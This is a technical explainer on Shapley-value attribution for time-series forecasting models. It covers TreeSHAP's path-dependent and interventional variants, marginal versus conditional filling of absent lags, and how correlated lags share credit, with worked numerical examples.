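# Shapley-value attribution for time-series models: TreeSHAP, WindowSHAP and what they assume about time

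## Lagged inputs and Shapley values

Shapley-value attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by dividing it among the model's inputs. Each input receives a signed number, its credit, and the credits add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. The division rule comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for splitting a team's payoff among its members. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko applied it to model predictions in 2010, and it became popular after *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) recast it as SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations).

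A time series is a sequence of measurements ordered in time, such as hourly electricity demand or a patient's heart rate. Models use such sequences to forecast the next value or to classify the whole sequence, and a grid operator or a doctor may want to know which past values moved the output. Shapley's rule does not refer to time, so someone has to decide what counts as one input, what replaces a past value when the method removes it, and whether the order of the values should matter. Different decisions can produce quite different credits for the same prediction.

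### Two ways to feed a series to a model

Suppose a weather station records 14, 15, 17, 16 and 18 degrees on five successive days, and a model forecasts each day from the three days before it. For the fifth day the analyst writes a table row with three columns: 16, 17 and 15. These are lags, past values of the series that serve as model inputs. Lag 1 is the most recent, so here lag 1 is 16 and lag 3 is 15. The fourth day gives another row (17, 15, 14), and so on along the series. A model with $p$ lags then computes

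$$\hat{y}_t = f(y_{t-1}, \dots, y_{t-p}),$$

which is the set-up that Cardenas, Arjona and Delicado (2026), in *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series*, study.

Tree ensembles, which add or average the outputs of many decision trees, take lagged inputs as columns in a single row. Each split in a tree compares one column with a threshold, and the order of the columns carries no information, so nothing in the input marks lag 1 as closer to lag 2 than to lag 24. Each variable has its own lag columns, so five variables with 24 lags each make a row of 120 columns.

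Neural networks for sequences usually take a grid instead, with one row per variable and one column per time step. Each entry in the grid is called a cell. A recurrent network reads the columns from oldest to newest and maintains a hidden state, a vector that summarises what came before. *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the simplest version of the state at step $t$ as $h_t = \sigma(W^{In} x_t + W^{Rec} h_{t-1} + b)$. This is a weighted mix of the new column $x_t$ and the previous state $h_{t-1}$, passed through a nonlinear function $\sigma$. A convolutional network slides a short filter along the time axis and applies the same weights at every position. Both architectures have adjacency in time built in.

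Researchers have sometimes concluded that flattened tables and sequences need different explanation methods. *Multivariate longitudinal data for survival analysis of cardiovascular event prediction*, which compared models for young adults, used SHAP for models that took flattened tables but not for those that took sequences, on the grounds that it would ignore dependencies over time. That objection applies more to the off-the-shelf software than to Shapley's rule. In *TimeSHAP*, Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2021) explain that the standard procedure alters only the newest column, while the hidden state still holds the rest of the history unaltered. They alter the whole grid instead, after which the rule applies to a sequence much as it does to a table row.

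### Input windows and explanation windows

The word "window" has two meanings in this literature. An input window is the stretch of past values the model uses to make one prediction. An explanation window is a group of time steps the attribution method treats as one unit.

*WindowSHAP*, by Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues, uses "window" in the second sense, for a group of time steps that share one attribution. Its clinical data include series of 120 hourly steps. Merging every ten adjacent hours leaves twelve windows per variable, but the model still receives all 120 hours. The general definition does not require the steps in a window to be adjacent. *ShaTS* (2025), a method for industrial anomaly detection, uses "window" in the first sense, for the stretch of history given to the model. In its experiment with larger windows, the model received more history, but the number of attributions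 stayed at 44, one for each sensor or actuator. Other work avoids the ambiguity by using the word "segment", as *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) does for runs of consecutive time points that share one attribution.

### The Shapley formula

A player is the unit that receives credit. It may be a lag, a cell, a whole time step, a whole variable or an explanation window. A coalition is a set of players whose real values the model receives while the rest count as absent. The value function $v$ assigns a number to every coalition $S$: the model's output when only the members of $S$ are present. With $N$ for the set of all $n$ players, the Shapley value of player $i$ is

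$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in output when $i$ joins coalition $S$. The fraction in front of it is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ have joined before $i$ if the players join one at a time in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in output when $i$ joins, taken over all orders of joining.

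For example, a model with two lags might output 2 when neither lag is present, 5 with lag 1 alone, 4 with lag 2 alone and 9 with both. The lags can be added in only two orders, lag 1 first or lag 2 first.

| Order of joining | Gain from lag 1 | Gain from lag 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lag 1, then lag 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 9 − 5 = 4 |
| Lag 2, then lag 1 | 9 − 4 = 5 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Average (the credit) | 4 | 3 |

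The credits of 4 and 3 add up to 7, which is 9 minus 2. Lag 1 alone raises the output by 3, and lag 2 alone raises it by 2. The remaining 2 units appear only when both lags are present. The formula splits them equally, so each lag's credit is 1 more than its effect alone.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the credits to add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the full output minus the baseline; in machine learning this property is usually called local accuracy. Symmetry gives equal credit to two players that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them. The null-player axiom gives zero to a player that adds nothing to any coalition. Linearity says that if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its credits are the same weighted sum of theirs. Linearity lets TreeSHAP, the algorithm in *Consistent Individualized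 Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018), explain an ensemble one tree at a time.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* why only one attribution satisfies these four axioms. Once the baseline is subtracted, any value function is a weighted sum of games that each have value 1 if all the members of some group are present and 0 otherwise. In each game, players outside the group get 0 by the null-player axiom, and the members get equal shares by symmetry and efficiency. By linearity, a player's total is the weighted sum of its shares in these games. The two-lag case is 3 times the game for lag 1 alone, plus 2 times the game for lag 2 alone, plus 2 times the game for the pair, so lag 1 gets 3 + 1 = 4 and lag 2 gets 2 + 1 = 3.

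So the credits are unique only for a given value function. The axioms don't specify how to obtain its values, which here are 2, 5, 4 and 9.

### Filling in absent values

*Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) points out that a trained model normally needs every input to produce an output. A model of two lags, for example, cannot run on lag 1 alone, so the method replaces lag 2 with a value from background data, which can be zeros, averages, or rows from the training set.

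The simplest option is one fixed reference value per input, but even then the choice of value can change the credits considerably. Sarpong and Commey use a toy model that multiplies its two inputs, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, at the point (1, 1). With a reference of (0, 0), the output stays at 0 unless both inputs take their real values, so each receives a credit of ½. With a reference of (1, 0), the first input already has its real value, so the second receives the whole credit of 1.

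Most methods average over many possible replacements. Write $x_S$ for the real values of the players in $S$, and $X_{\bar S}$ for the absent inputs, treated as random. The marginal value function, also called interventional, is

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

It draws replacements from the background data without regard to the values that are present. The conditional value function, also called observational, is

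$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr],$$

and it averages over replacements that are likely given the values that are present.

In a temperature model on a July day, lag 1 might be 30 degrees and lag 2 absent. The marginal function may fill lag 2 with −5 from a January row, so the model forecasts from an overnight jump of 35 degrees, which its training data never contained. The conditional function fills lag 2 with what usually precedes a 30-degree day, perhaps 28 or 31. The two functions would agree if the inputs were independent, but neighbouring values of a series rarely are.

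Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional function, then made it computable by assuming that inputs are independent, which turns it into the marginal one. The marginal version is still widely used, and recent releases of TreeSHAP default to it, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, hold that it gives misleading results when inputs depend strongly on one another, and their package estimates the conditional function instead. This requires a separate conditional distribution for every coalition, so the analyst has to model the data as well as explain the original model. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between the two functions a catch-22 and add that the conditional function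 can credit an input that the model ignores if it helps to predict others that the model uses. The null-player axiom does not prevent this, because it applies to $v$ rather than $f$.

A few recent time-series methods also change what $v$ measures. *TempShap* (2026) defines the value of a coalition as the negative squared forecast error, $-(Y - \hat{Y}|_S)^2$, where $Y$ is the observed outcome. A positive credit then means that a cell made the forecast more accurate, not necessarily higher. These credits can be computed only once the outcome is known.

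With any of these value functions, the number of coalitions doubles with each added lag, so 24 lags give $2^{24}$, or nearly 17 million. Sarpong and Commey regard exact calculation as generally infeasible beyond about 20 players. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose estimator that Lundberg and Lee introduced, evaluates only a random sample of coalitions. It then fits a linear model that predicts each coalition's value from which players are present, giving the most weight to very small and very large coalitions. The model's coefficients are the estimated Shapley values. LIME, an earlier method, also fits a simple model around one input, but its weights do not in general recover Shapley values.

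### Three choices behind every method

Every Shapley-value method requires a choice of players, the inputs or groups of inputs that receive credit. Jullum and colleagues fitted a linear model with two lags to daily temperatures and explained a one-day-ahead forecast relative to the series mean of 15.3 degrees. With each lag as a player, lag 1 received −5.98 and lag 2 received −4.67. With both lags merged into one player, the efficiency property alone sets that player's credit at −10.65, and the attribution no longer shows how the lags' contributions differ.

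Merging or splitting players can also change the credit of the other players. Kumar and colleagues derive the credits under the conditional value function when a table contains the same input twice, and their formulas apply to the two-lag case above. Suppose the table holds lag 2 in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. The outputs of 2, 5, 4 and 9 stay the same, but lag 1 now joins after at least one copy of lag 2 in two thirds of the orders instead of half. Its credit rises from 4 to about 4.33, and the two copies of lag 2 receive about 1.33 each, or 2.67 together instead of 3. For a similar reason, *TempShap* warns that adding up the credits of a variable's cells does not in general give the credit that the variable would receive as a single player.

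Shapley methods for time series also require a choice of how to fill in absent values, and the options go beyond marginal and conditional sampling. Bento and colleagues replace absent cells with training averages. Cardenas and colleagues criticise zeros, unconditional means and marginal samples as generic, and fill in an absent lag with a one-step forecast from the model itself. This keeps the substitute consistent with the values around it, but any error in what the model has learned about the series carries over into the explanation.

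The standard formula gives equal weight to every order in which players can join, including those in which yesterday's value joins before last week's. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) drops the symmetry axiom, keeps the other three, and lets the analyst choose the weights. For a time series, it allows only the order from oldest to newest, so each step gets credit for what it adds to the steps before it. In the two-lag case, lag 2 joins first and gets 2 instead of 3, and lag 1 gets 5 instead of 4.

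The shift can be large on longer series. Frye and colleagues trained a recurrent network to detect epileptic seizures in one-second brain recordings of 178 steps, and averaged the credits over many recordings. With time-ordered joining, the credits fell by a factor of roughly 100 after the first 25 steps, whereas the ordinary Shapley values varied by less than a factor of ten over the whole recording. The ordering may not explain all of this difference, because the time-ordered values used the conditional value function and the ordinary values used the marginal one.

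## How TreeSHAP computes attributions from lagged inputs

For tree ensembles, TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values in a fraction of a second, even with dozens of lags, because each path through a tree tests only a few columns. It treats each column, including each lag, as a separate player and averages that column's contribution equally over every order in which the columns can be added. To handle absent columns, path-dependent TreeSHAP uses the training counts stored in the tree, while interventional TreeSHAP uses rows of background data. When lags are correlated, the two variants can give attributions that differ in size, rank and even sign.

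### Averaging branches by training counts

A decision tree starts at a root node, which compares a row's value in one column with a threshold and sends the row left or right. Further nodes do the same until the row reaches a leaf, which holds the output. The trained tree also stores how many training rows passed through each node.

Lundberg and colleagues obtain the value of a coalition from these counts alone. Their recursion starts at the root and applies one rule at every node. If the node's column is present, it follows the branch that the explained row takes. If the column is absent, it goes down both branches and averages the results, giving each branch a weight equal to its share of the node's training rows. For a node $j$ with children $a$ and $b$ and training counts $r$, the value in the absent case is

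$$g(j) = \frac{r_a}{r_j}\,g(a) + \frac{r_b}{r_j}\,g(b).$$

In a small example, a model has two lagged inputs, each either high or low. Of 100 training rows, 45 have both lags high, 45 have both low, and 5 fall in each of the two mixed cases. The model is a single tree that outputs 10 if both lags are high and 0 otherwise. It splits on lag 1 first. If lag 1 is low, the tree outputs 0; if lag 1 is high, it then splits on lag 2. The row to explain has both lags high, so the prediction is 10. The baseline is the training average, 4.5.

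When only lag 1 is present, the recursion follows the high branch, which holds 50 training rows. Because lag 2 is absent, the recursion averages over those rows. 45 of them lead to an output of 10 and the other 5 to 0, so the value is 9. When only lag 2 is present, the recursion averages the two branches at the root, each of which holds half the training rows. The low branch gives 0 and the high branch gives 10, because lag 2 is high, so the value is 5.

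| Value function | Neither | Lag 1 alone | Lag 2 alone | Both | Credit of lag 1 | Credit of lag 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, lag 1 at the root | 4.5 | 9 | 5 | 10 | 4.75 | 0.75 |
| Path-dependent, lag 2 at the root | 4.5 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 0.75 | 4.75 |
| Marginal | 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Conditional | 4.5 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 2.75 | 2.75 |

The two lags play identical roles in the model and the data, so the marginal and conditional value functions each give them equal credit. Path-dependent TreeSHAP gives the lag at the root more than six times as much credit as the other, and swapping the split order swaps the credits. The table shows why. The counts below the root cover only rows in which lag 1 is high, so the value for lag 1 alone is 9, the conditional value. The counts at the root cover all rows, regardless of lag 2, so the value for lag 2 alone is 5, the marginal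 value. The method was meant to estimate the conditional function, but here it mixes conditional and marginal values depending on which lag the tree tests first.

### Tracking coalition sizes along a path

Running this recursion separately for every coalition takes on the order of $TL2^M$ steps, for $T$ trees with up to $L$ leaves each and $M$ columns. Lundberg and colleagues compute the same credits much faster by working leaf by leaf.

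Each column on the path to a leaf has two fractions. The zero fraction $z$, used when the column is absent from the coalition, is the share of training rows at that column's split that continue towards the leaf. The one fraction $o$, used when the column is present, is 1 if the explained row continues towards the leaf and 0 otherwise. A leaf's contribution to the coalition's value is its output multiplied by the applicable fraction for each column on the path.

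When column $i$ joins a coalition, its factor changes from $z_i$ to $o_i$ and the other factors stay as they are. From a leaf with output $u$, the column therefore receives

$$u\,(o_i - z_i)\times(\text{the product of the other columns' fractions, averaged over all orders of joining}).$$

In the two-lag tree, only one leaf has a non-zero output, which is 10. On the path to that leaf, the zero fraction is 50/100 = 0.5 for lag 1 and 45/50 = 0.9 for lag 2, and both one fractions are 1. Lag 2 is added before lag 1 in half of the orders, so lag 1's credit uses the average of lag 2's two fractions, (0.9 + 1)/2 = 0.95. This credit is 10 × (1 − 0.5) × 0.95 = 4.75. For lag 2, the corresponding average is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75, and the credit is 10 × (1 − 0.9) × 0.75 = 0.75.

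On a longer path with $D$ columns, the average runs over $2^D$ subsets of columns. The Shapley formula weights each subset by its size, so the algorithm keeps a separate running total for each size, which requires only $D + 1$ numbers.

A step named EXTEND updates these totals whenever the path adds a column. Each coalition of size $k$ becomes two coalitions, one of size $k$ without the new column, multiplied by $z$, and one of size $k + 1$ with it, multiplied by $o$. Ignoring the Shapley weights, the totals for sizes 0, 1 and 2 after two columns are $z_1z_2$, $o_1z_2 + z_1o_2$ and $o_1o_2$.

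UNWIND reverses an EXTEND. At a leaf, the algorithm unwinds each column in turn to get the totals for the other columns, which the credit formula above requires. It also unwinds a column when the path splits on it a second time, for example when a tree first tests whether lag 1 is above 10 degrees and later whether it is above 20. It then multiplies the fractions from the two splits and enters the column again, so each lag remains a single player.

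Each of these steps takes time proportional to the path length, and a leaf needs one UNWIND per column on its path. If $D$ is now the maximum depth, the total running time is $O(TLD^2)$ instead of $O(TL2^M)$. For 24 lags and trees of depth 6, this reduces a factor of nearly 17 million to 36. The bound doesn't depend on the number of columns, so adding lags slows the calculation only if the trees become deeper, larger or more numerous. Lundberg and colleagues report 0.08 seconds to explain a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 inputs, built with XGBoost, a library for boosted trees.

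### Substituting background rows

The interventional variant came with *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), from Lundberg's group. Laberge and Pequignot (2022), in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, later supplied the first detailed proof that it works. The algorithm compares the explained row with one background row at a time. Each coalition corresponds to a hybrid row, which takes its present columns from the explained row and its absent columns from the background row. The number of hybrids is again exponential, but the algorithm never builds them. It walks down the tree with both rows and applies three rules:

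1. If both rows take the same branch, it follows that branch and records nothing.
2. If they part at a column that is new to the path, it explores both branches. Hybrids reach the explained row's branch only if the column is present, and the background row's branch only if it is absent, so the algorithm records that condition for each branch.
3. If they part at a column that already has a condition, it follows the branch that the condition allows.

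Suppose the path to a leaf with output $u$ requires $p$ columns to be present and $q$ to be absent. A column from the first group adds $u$ only if it joins after the rest of its group and before every column in the second, so its credit is $u\,(p-1)!\,q!/(p+q)!$. A column from the second group removes $u$ only if it joins after every column in the first group and before the rest of its own, so its credit is $-u\,p!\,(q-1)!/(p+q)!$. These two expressions replace the sum over coalitions.

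For the two-lag model, there are only four kinds of background row.

| Background row | Share of data | Credit of lag 1 | Credit of lag 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Both low | 0.45 | 5 | 5 |
| Lag 1 low, lag 2 high | 0.05 | 10 | 0 |
| Lag 1 high, lag 2 low | 0.05 | 0 | 10 |
| Weighted average | | 2.75 | 2.75 |

The result depends only on the model's outputs and the background data, so it is the same whichever lag is at the root.

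Interventional TreeSHAP passes through every tree once for each background row. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) gives the running time of one explanation as $O(TLR)$ for $R$ background rows. In timings from *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2025), explaining a model with 20 trees of depth 5 took 4.86 seconds for 1,000 rows against 1,000 background rows, and 295 seconds for 8,000 against 8,000. Path-dependent TreeSHAP took 0.016 seconds to explain the same 1,000 rows and 0.09 seconds to explain the 8,000.

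Newer algorithms avoid most of that computation. Liu and colleagues' FastPD first sends the background rows through each tree. For every leaf and every subset of the columns on its path, it stores the rows that would reach that leaf if the tree ignored its splits on those columns. It can then explain a prediction just by looking up counts, and the 8,000-row job took 1.26 seconds. The number of subsets doubles with each extra column on a path, so the method suits shallow trees.

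Filom and colleagues use a different shortcut for CatBoost, a boosting library whose trees use the same split across each level. The leaf counts of such trees give all the probabilities needed to compute marginal attributions. Their algorithm computes the attributions for every leaf once, stores them in tables and needs no background data afterwards.

### Which variant the software runs

Since version 0.47, the SHAP Python library has defaulted to a setting called "auto", which runs interventional TreeSHAP, and so uses the marginal value function, if the user supplies background data. Otherwise it runs path-dependent TreeSHAP. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list no further change to this default from version 0.47.0 (March 2025) through version 0.52.0 (May 2026). The newer library shapiq defaults to the path-dependent mode, and Liu and colleagues note that XGBoost and LightGBM also use the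 path-dependent variant. An analyst who passes only a fitted forecasting model to any of these tools will usually get credits that depend on split order.

The choice of variant also limits which quantities the attributions can add up to. For an XGBoost model that classifies series into two classes, the default attributions add up to log-odds, not a probability. According to the SHAP documentation, the library can explain the probability or the model's loss directly only with the interventional variant.

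The same documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random background rows. But Liu and colleagues found that the library used at most 100, and they had to modify it to run their timings with more. Since version 0.52.0, it has logged a message when it samples the background data. The sampling error can be noticeable with 100 random rows. In the two-lag example, each credit is centered on 2.75 with a standard error of about 0.3.

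### Equal models with different credits

Path-dependent TreeSHAP was developed partly to fix a similar fault in an earlier method by Saabas. Saabas's method follows the row being explained down the tree and credits the feature at each split with the resulting change in average output. Lundberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tree for disease risk that outputs 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average output, which serves as the baseline, is 20. For a patient with both symptoms, Saabas's method gives 20 to fever, which the tree tests first, and 40 to cough. TreeSHAP averages over both orders of adding the symptoms and gives 30 to each. This averaging removes the effect of split order here because the symptoms are independent, but it does not do so when inputs are correlated.

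Filom and colleagues constructed a case in which this changes the ranking of the inputs. Their model has two inputs and outputs 2.03 if the second is negative. If the second is positive, it outputs 1 when the first is negative and 2 when the first is positive. One tree splits on the second input at the root, and the other splits on the first. Training algorithms choose splits by how much variation remains in the outputs afterwards. The two root splits leave almost the same amount, 0.160 and 0.158, so ordinary training could plausibly produce either tree.

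For rows with an output of 1, which make up 27% of the data, the first tree yields path-dependent credits of −0.49 for the first input and −0.25 for the second. The second tree yields −0.29 and −0.45. The trees rank the inputs' influence in opposite orders, although they return the same output for every row. The marginal credits are −0.395 and −0.345 for both trees.

Liu and colleagues give an example in which an input's attribution changes sign depending on which input the tree splits on first. Their model outputs 10 if two inputs are both low or both high, and −5 otherwise. Both are low in 20% of the data, both are high in 60%, and each mixed case makes up 10%. For a row with both inputs low, the prediction of 10 is 3 above the baseline. TreeSHAP gives the first input 4.25 if the tree splits on it first and −1.25 if the tree splits on the other input first, whereas its marginal Shapley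 value is 1.5. If the inputs were successive values of a series, with the first input the latest, an analyst would conclude from one tree that the latest value had raised the forecast, and from the other that it had lowered it. More training data does not remove the disagreement, because the share of rows reaching each node settles at the same proportions.

The cause is an assumption that Zhou, Chen and Hu (2022) call the path dependency problem in *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees*. When a split's column is absent, the probability of each branch should depend on all the columns that are present. TreeSHAP instead uses the share of training rows that take each branch at that node, which reflects only the splits above it. In the two-lag tree, lag 1 is 90% likely to be high when lag 2 is high, but TreeSHAP uses the 50% share at the root.

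Zhou and colleagues replace the counts with small classifiers, which predict the branch at each split from a few of the present columns most closely related to it. An accurate classifier at the root of the two-lag tree would return 0.9, which would raise the value of lag 2 alone from 5 to 9 and make both credits 2.75. However, the method first fits a single shallow tree, with a simple regression model in each leaf, to the original model's outputs, so the credits describe this approximation rather than the original model.

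The distortion also affects interactions. TreeSHAP can divide each column's credit into a main effect and interactions with other columns. This takes $O(TMLD^2)$ time because TreeSHAP repeats the calculation for each column, with that column fixed as present and then as absent. For two lags, the interaction is the value with both present, minus the value with each alone, plus the value with neither. The marginal function gives 10 − 5 − 5 + 4.5 = 4.5, most of the 5.5 units to be divided, which fits a model that needs both lags to be high. The path-dependent version gives 10 − 9 − 5 + 4.5 = 0.5, as if the lags acted almost separately.

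The size of this effect depends on how correlated the inputs are. Liu and colleagues trained XGBoost models on 96 benchmark datasets and measured the importance of main effects and interactions, using either training counts or the full background data. The path-dependent results, which use training counts, differed from the full-background results by more than 30% in 33 datasets. Results from only 50 background rows differed by that much in 18 datasets, and results from 100 rows in 9. These were general tabular datasets, and lag tables are likely harder. In the simulations, path-dependent TreeSHAP did noticeably worse when the pairwise correlation was 0.7, and adjacent hours of temperature or electricity demand are often more strongly correlated than that.

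An ensemble can reduce the effect. If half the trees in a forest split first on lag 1 and half on lag 2, then by linearity each lag in the two-lag example would receive 2.75. But this balance isn't guaranteed, especially in boosting, where each new tree corrects the errors of the previous ones.

For lagged inputs, the interventional variant is the safer choice for describing what the model computes, although its hybrid rows may be unlike any in the data. Liu and colleagues accept this when studying the model itself, because its behaviour outside the training data can be of interest. They warn that the same extrapolation can distort conclusions about the process that generated the data, which is often what a forecaster wants to understand.

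### Column order, unused lags and rolling means

Neither variant uses the order of the columns. Swapping lag 1 and lag 24 throughout the table and the trees would swap their attributions and change nothing else. The attributions also don't have to vary smoothly from one lag to the next. If the trees split on lag 3 but hardly ever on lag 2, lag 2 will receive little attribution, even in a series where the two lags are almost equal.

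TreeSHAP also explains each row separately. In the weather table from the previous section, the fourth day's temperature of 16 degrees is lag 1 in the forecast for the fifth day and lag 2 in the forecast for the sixth. Its attributions in the two forecasts need not be related.

A single tree's thresholds divide the input space into a grid of boxes. Filom and colleagues proved for both variants that credits are constant within each box, so they change only when a value crosses a threshold. If a tree splits on lag 1 at 15 and 20 degrees, a rise in lag 1 from 16 to 19 changes no credits, but a rise from 19 to 21 may change several, including those of other lags. An ensemble has many more thresholds, so the jumps are smaller, but its credits still change in steps even when the series is smooth.

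Both variants of TreeSHAP give zero to a lag that no tree uses, which the conditional value function would not guarantee. A zero therefore means that the model ignores the lag, not that the lag is unrelated to the outcome. When lags 1 and 2 carry nearly the same information, training may select either one. Some libraries let each tree choose from a random subset of the columns, which forces some trees to use the second-best lag and so tends to spread the credit. Linear models make it easier to see how correlated lags share credit when a model uses all of them.

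Tables for tree models often contain columns computed from the lags, such as a rolling mean. TreeSHAP treats each of these as a separate player, with no record of how it was computed. Suppose the weather table has a fourth column with the mean of the three lags. For the row with lags of 16, 17 and 15 degrees, that column holds 16. In a coalition without lag 1, interventional TreeSHAP may take a value of −5 from a January row and leave the mean at 16, although the mean of −5, 17 and 15 is 9. No series of temperatures could produce that row, but the trees still return an output for it, which counts towards the credits. The interventional approach breaks the correlations between columns in general, as Laberge and Pequignot point out, and with derived columns it also breaks exact arithmetic relationships.

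Path-dependent TreeSHAP doesn't build hybrid rows, but it also ignores the dependence between columns. Suppose a tree's root splits on lag 1 at 0 degrees, and every column except lag 1 is present. If the other two lags are 17 and 15 degrees and the mean of all three is 16, lag 1 must be 3 × 16 − 17 − 15 = 16 degrees. The recursion still weights the branch for freezing days by its share of the training rows.

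Derived columns also change what a lag's credit means. Suppose a model's output equals the rolling-mean column and the background is all zeros. The mean receives the full credit of 16 and each lag receives 0, although a rise of 3 degrees in lag 1 would raise the forecast by 1. If the analyst replaced measurements in the series and recomputed the mean each time, the three lags would receive about 5.33, 5.67 and 5. TreeSHAP cannot do this because it works on the finished table. In a model that uses both lag and rolling-mean columns, lag 1's credit covers only the effect of its own column, and its effect through the mean is counted in the mean's credit.

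Treating related columns as a single player prevents impossible combinations of their values. Laberge and Pequignot extend interventional TreeSHAP to do this for one-hot columns, which represent a category by a row of zeros with a single one. Forecasting tables often encode the day of the week this way, and treating the seven columns as separate players produces rows that belong to two weekdays at once or to none. Grouping these columns loses little useful detail, since nobody needs separate credits for "Monday" and "not Tuesday". Rolling means are harder to group because each one must share a group with every lag it covers. If the table contains means over 3, 7 and 24 hours alongside 24 hourly lags, the only group that keeps them all consistent is the variable's entire history, and the attribution can no longer distinguish one lag from another.

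## How correlated lags share credit

Successive values of a series usually carry much of the same information. Even if a model uses only yesterday's value, the value from the day before could still predict most of the forecast. Shapley methods differ in how much credit they give that older value. Marginal filling gives it none, conditional filling gives it a share, and a rule that adds older values first can give it most of the total. A linear model with two lags shows all three outcomes exactly.

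### Two lags in a linear model

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the values of lag 1 and lag 2, rescaled so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their correlation is $r$, and the model's forecast is $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$. When neither lag is present, both value functions return the average forecast, which is 0.

Marginal filling replaces an absent lag with draws that average 0. Adding lag $i$ then changes the output by $b_ix_i$, whether or not the other lag is already present, so its credit is $b_ix_i$. The same holds for any number of inputs. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the general form as $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, the coefficient times the input's difference from its mean.

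Conditional filling uses the present lag to predict the absent one. If the lags are jointly normal, the expected value of the absent lag is $r$ times the value of the present one, so

$$v(\{1\}) = b_1x_1 + r\,b_2x_1, \qquad v(\{2\}) = b_2x_2 + r\,b_1x_2.$$

Lag 1 adds $v(\{1\})$ if it joins first and $b_1(x_1 - r x_2)$ if it joins second. The average of the two is its credit:

$$\phi_1 = b_1x_1 + \frac{r}{2}\,(b_2x_1 - b_1x_2).$$

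Lag 2 receives $b_2x_2$ minus the same correction, so correlation moves credit between the lags and leaves the total alone.

Suppose the model uses only lag 1, with $b_1 = 0.8$ and $b_2 = 0$, the correlation between the lags is 0.8, and both lags equal 1. These numbers fit an ordinary series in which each value is 0.8 times the previous one plus noise. Neighbouring values then have a correlation of 0.8, and the best forecast is 0.8 times lag 1.

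| Rule | Lag 1 alone | Lag 2 alone | Both | Credit of lag 1 | Credit of lag 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Conditional, older value first | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

Under conditional filling, a value of 1 at lag 2 suggests that lag 1 is near 0.8, which would make the forecast 0.64. Lag 2 is credited with that 0.64 whenever it joins first, which happens in half the orders under the ordinary Shapley formula and in all of them if older values must join first. In those orders, lag 1 gets $b_1(x_1 - r x_2)$, its coefficient times the part of its value not predicted from lag 2.

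The differences grow when the series has just jumped. If lag 2 is −1 instead of 1, the forecast is still 0.80 and the marginal credits are still 0.80 and 0. The conditional credits become 1.12 and −0.32, or 1.44 and −0.64 with the older value first. In both cases lag 1 gets more credit than the whole forecast, because lag 2 alone implies a negative forecast.

Conditional credits also depend on how many lags the table contains, including lags that the model ignores. For the same series and model, with every past value equal to 1, lag 1's conditional credit is 0.48 with two lags in the table, 0.39 with three and 0.32 with 24. In the 24-lag table, 60% of the credit goes to columns with a coefficient of zero. If older values must join first, a three-lag table gives 0.16 to lag 1, 0.13 to lag 2 and 0.51 to lag 3. The oldest column gets the most because it stands in for everything before it. With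 24 lags, the oldest gets less than 0.01 and lag 1 gets the most, still at 0.16.

Conditional credits are harder to compute too. For a linear model with normally distributed inputs, Chen and colleagues derive matrices that turn any row into its exact credits, but building them requires summing over all coalitions. They can instead estimate the matrices from a sample of coalitions. In their simulations with three inputs, these estimates converged more slowly as the correlation rose, so they may also converge slowly for lag tables, whose columns are often strongly correlated.

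### True to the model or true to the data

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* by Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) makes the clearest case for marginal filling. It separates the numbers that a program receives from the real quantities they record. Changing one number while leaving the others alone shows how it affects the output. The others keep their usual joint distribution, as marginal filling assumes. Dependence between the real quantities is irrelevant because changing an input to the program doesn't change any of those quantities.

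Janzing and colleagues give the example of a model that returns the first of two binary inputs, in data where the two are always equal and each value is equally common. When both are 1, the prediction is ½ above the average. Conditional filling credits ¼ to each input, even though the model never uses the second. They conclude that SHAP's independence assumption, which Lundberg and Lee had introduced as a shortcut, gives the right quantity, and that trying to improve it with better conditional estimates is a mistake.

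This argument applies, for instance, to a sensor fault. In the two-lag example, an error of one standard deviation in the lag 1 reading changes the forecast by 0.8, while the same error at lag 2 does not affect it.

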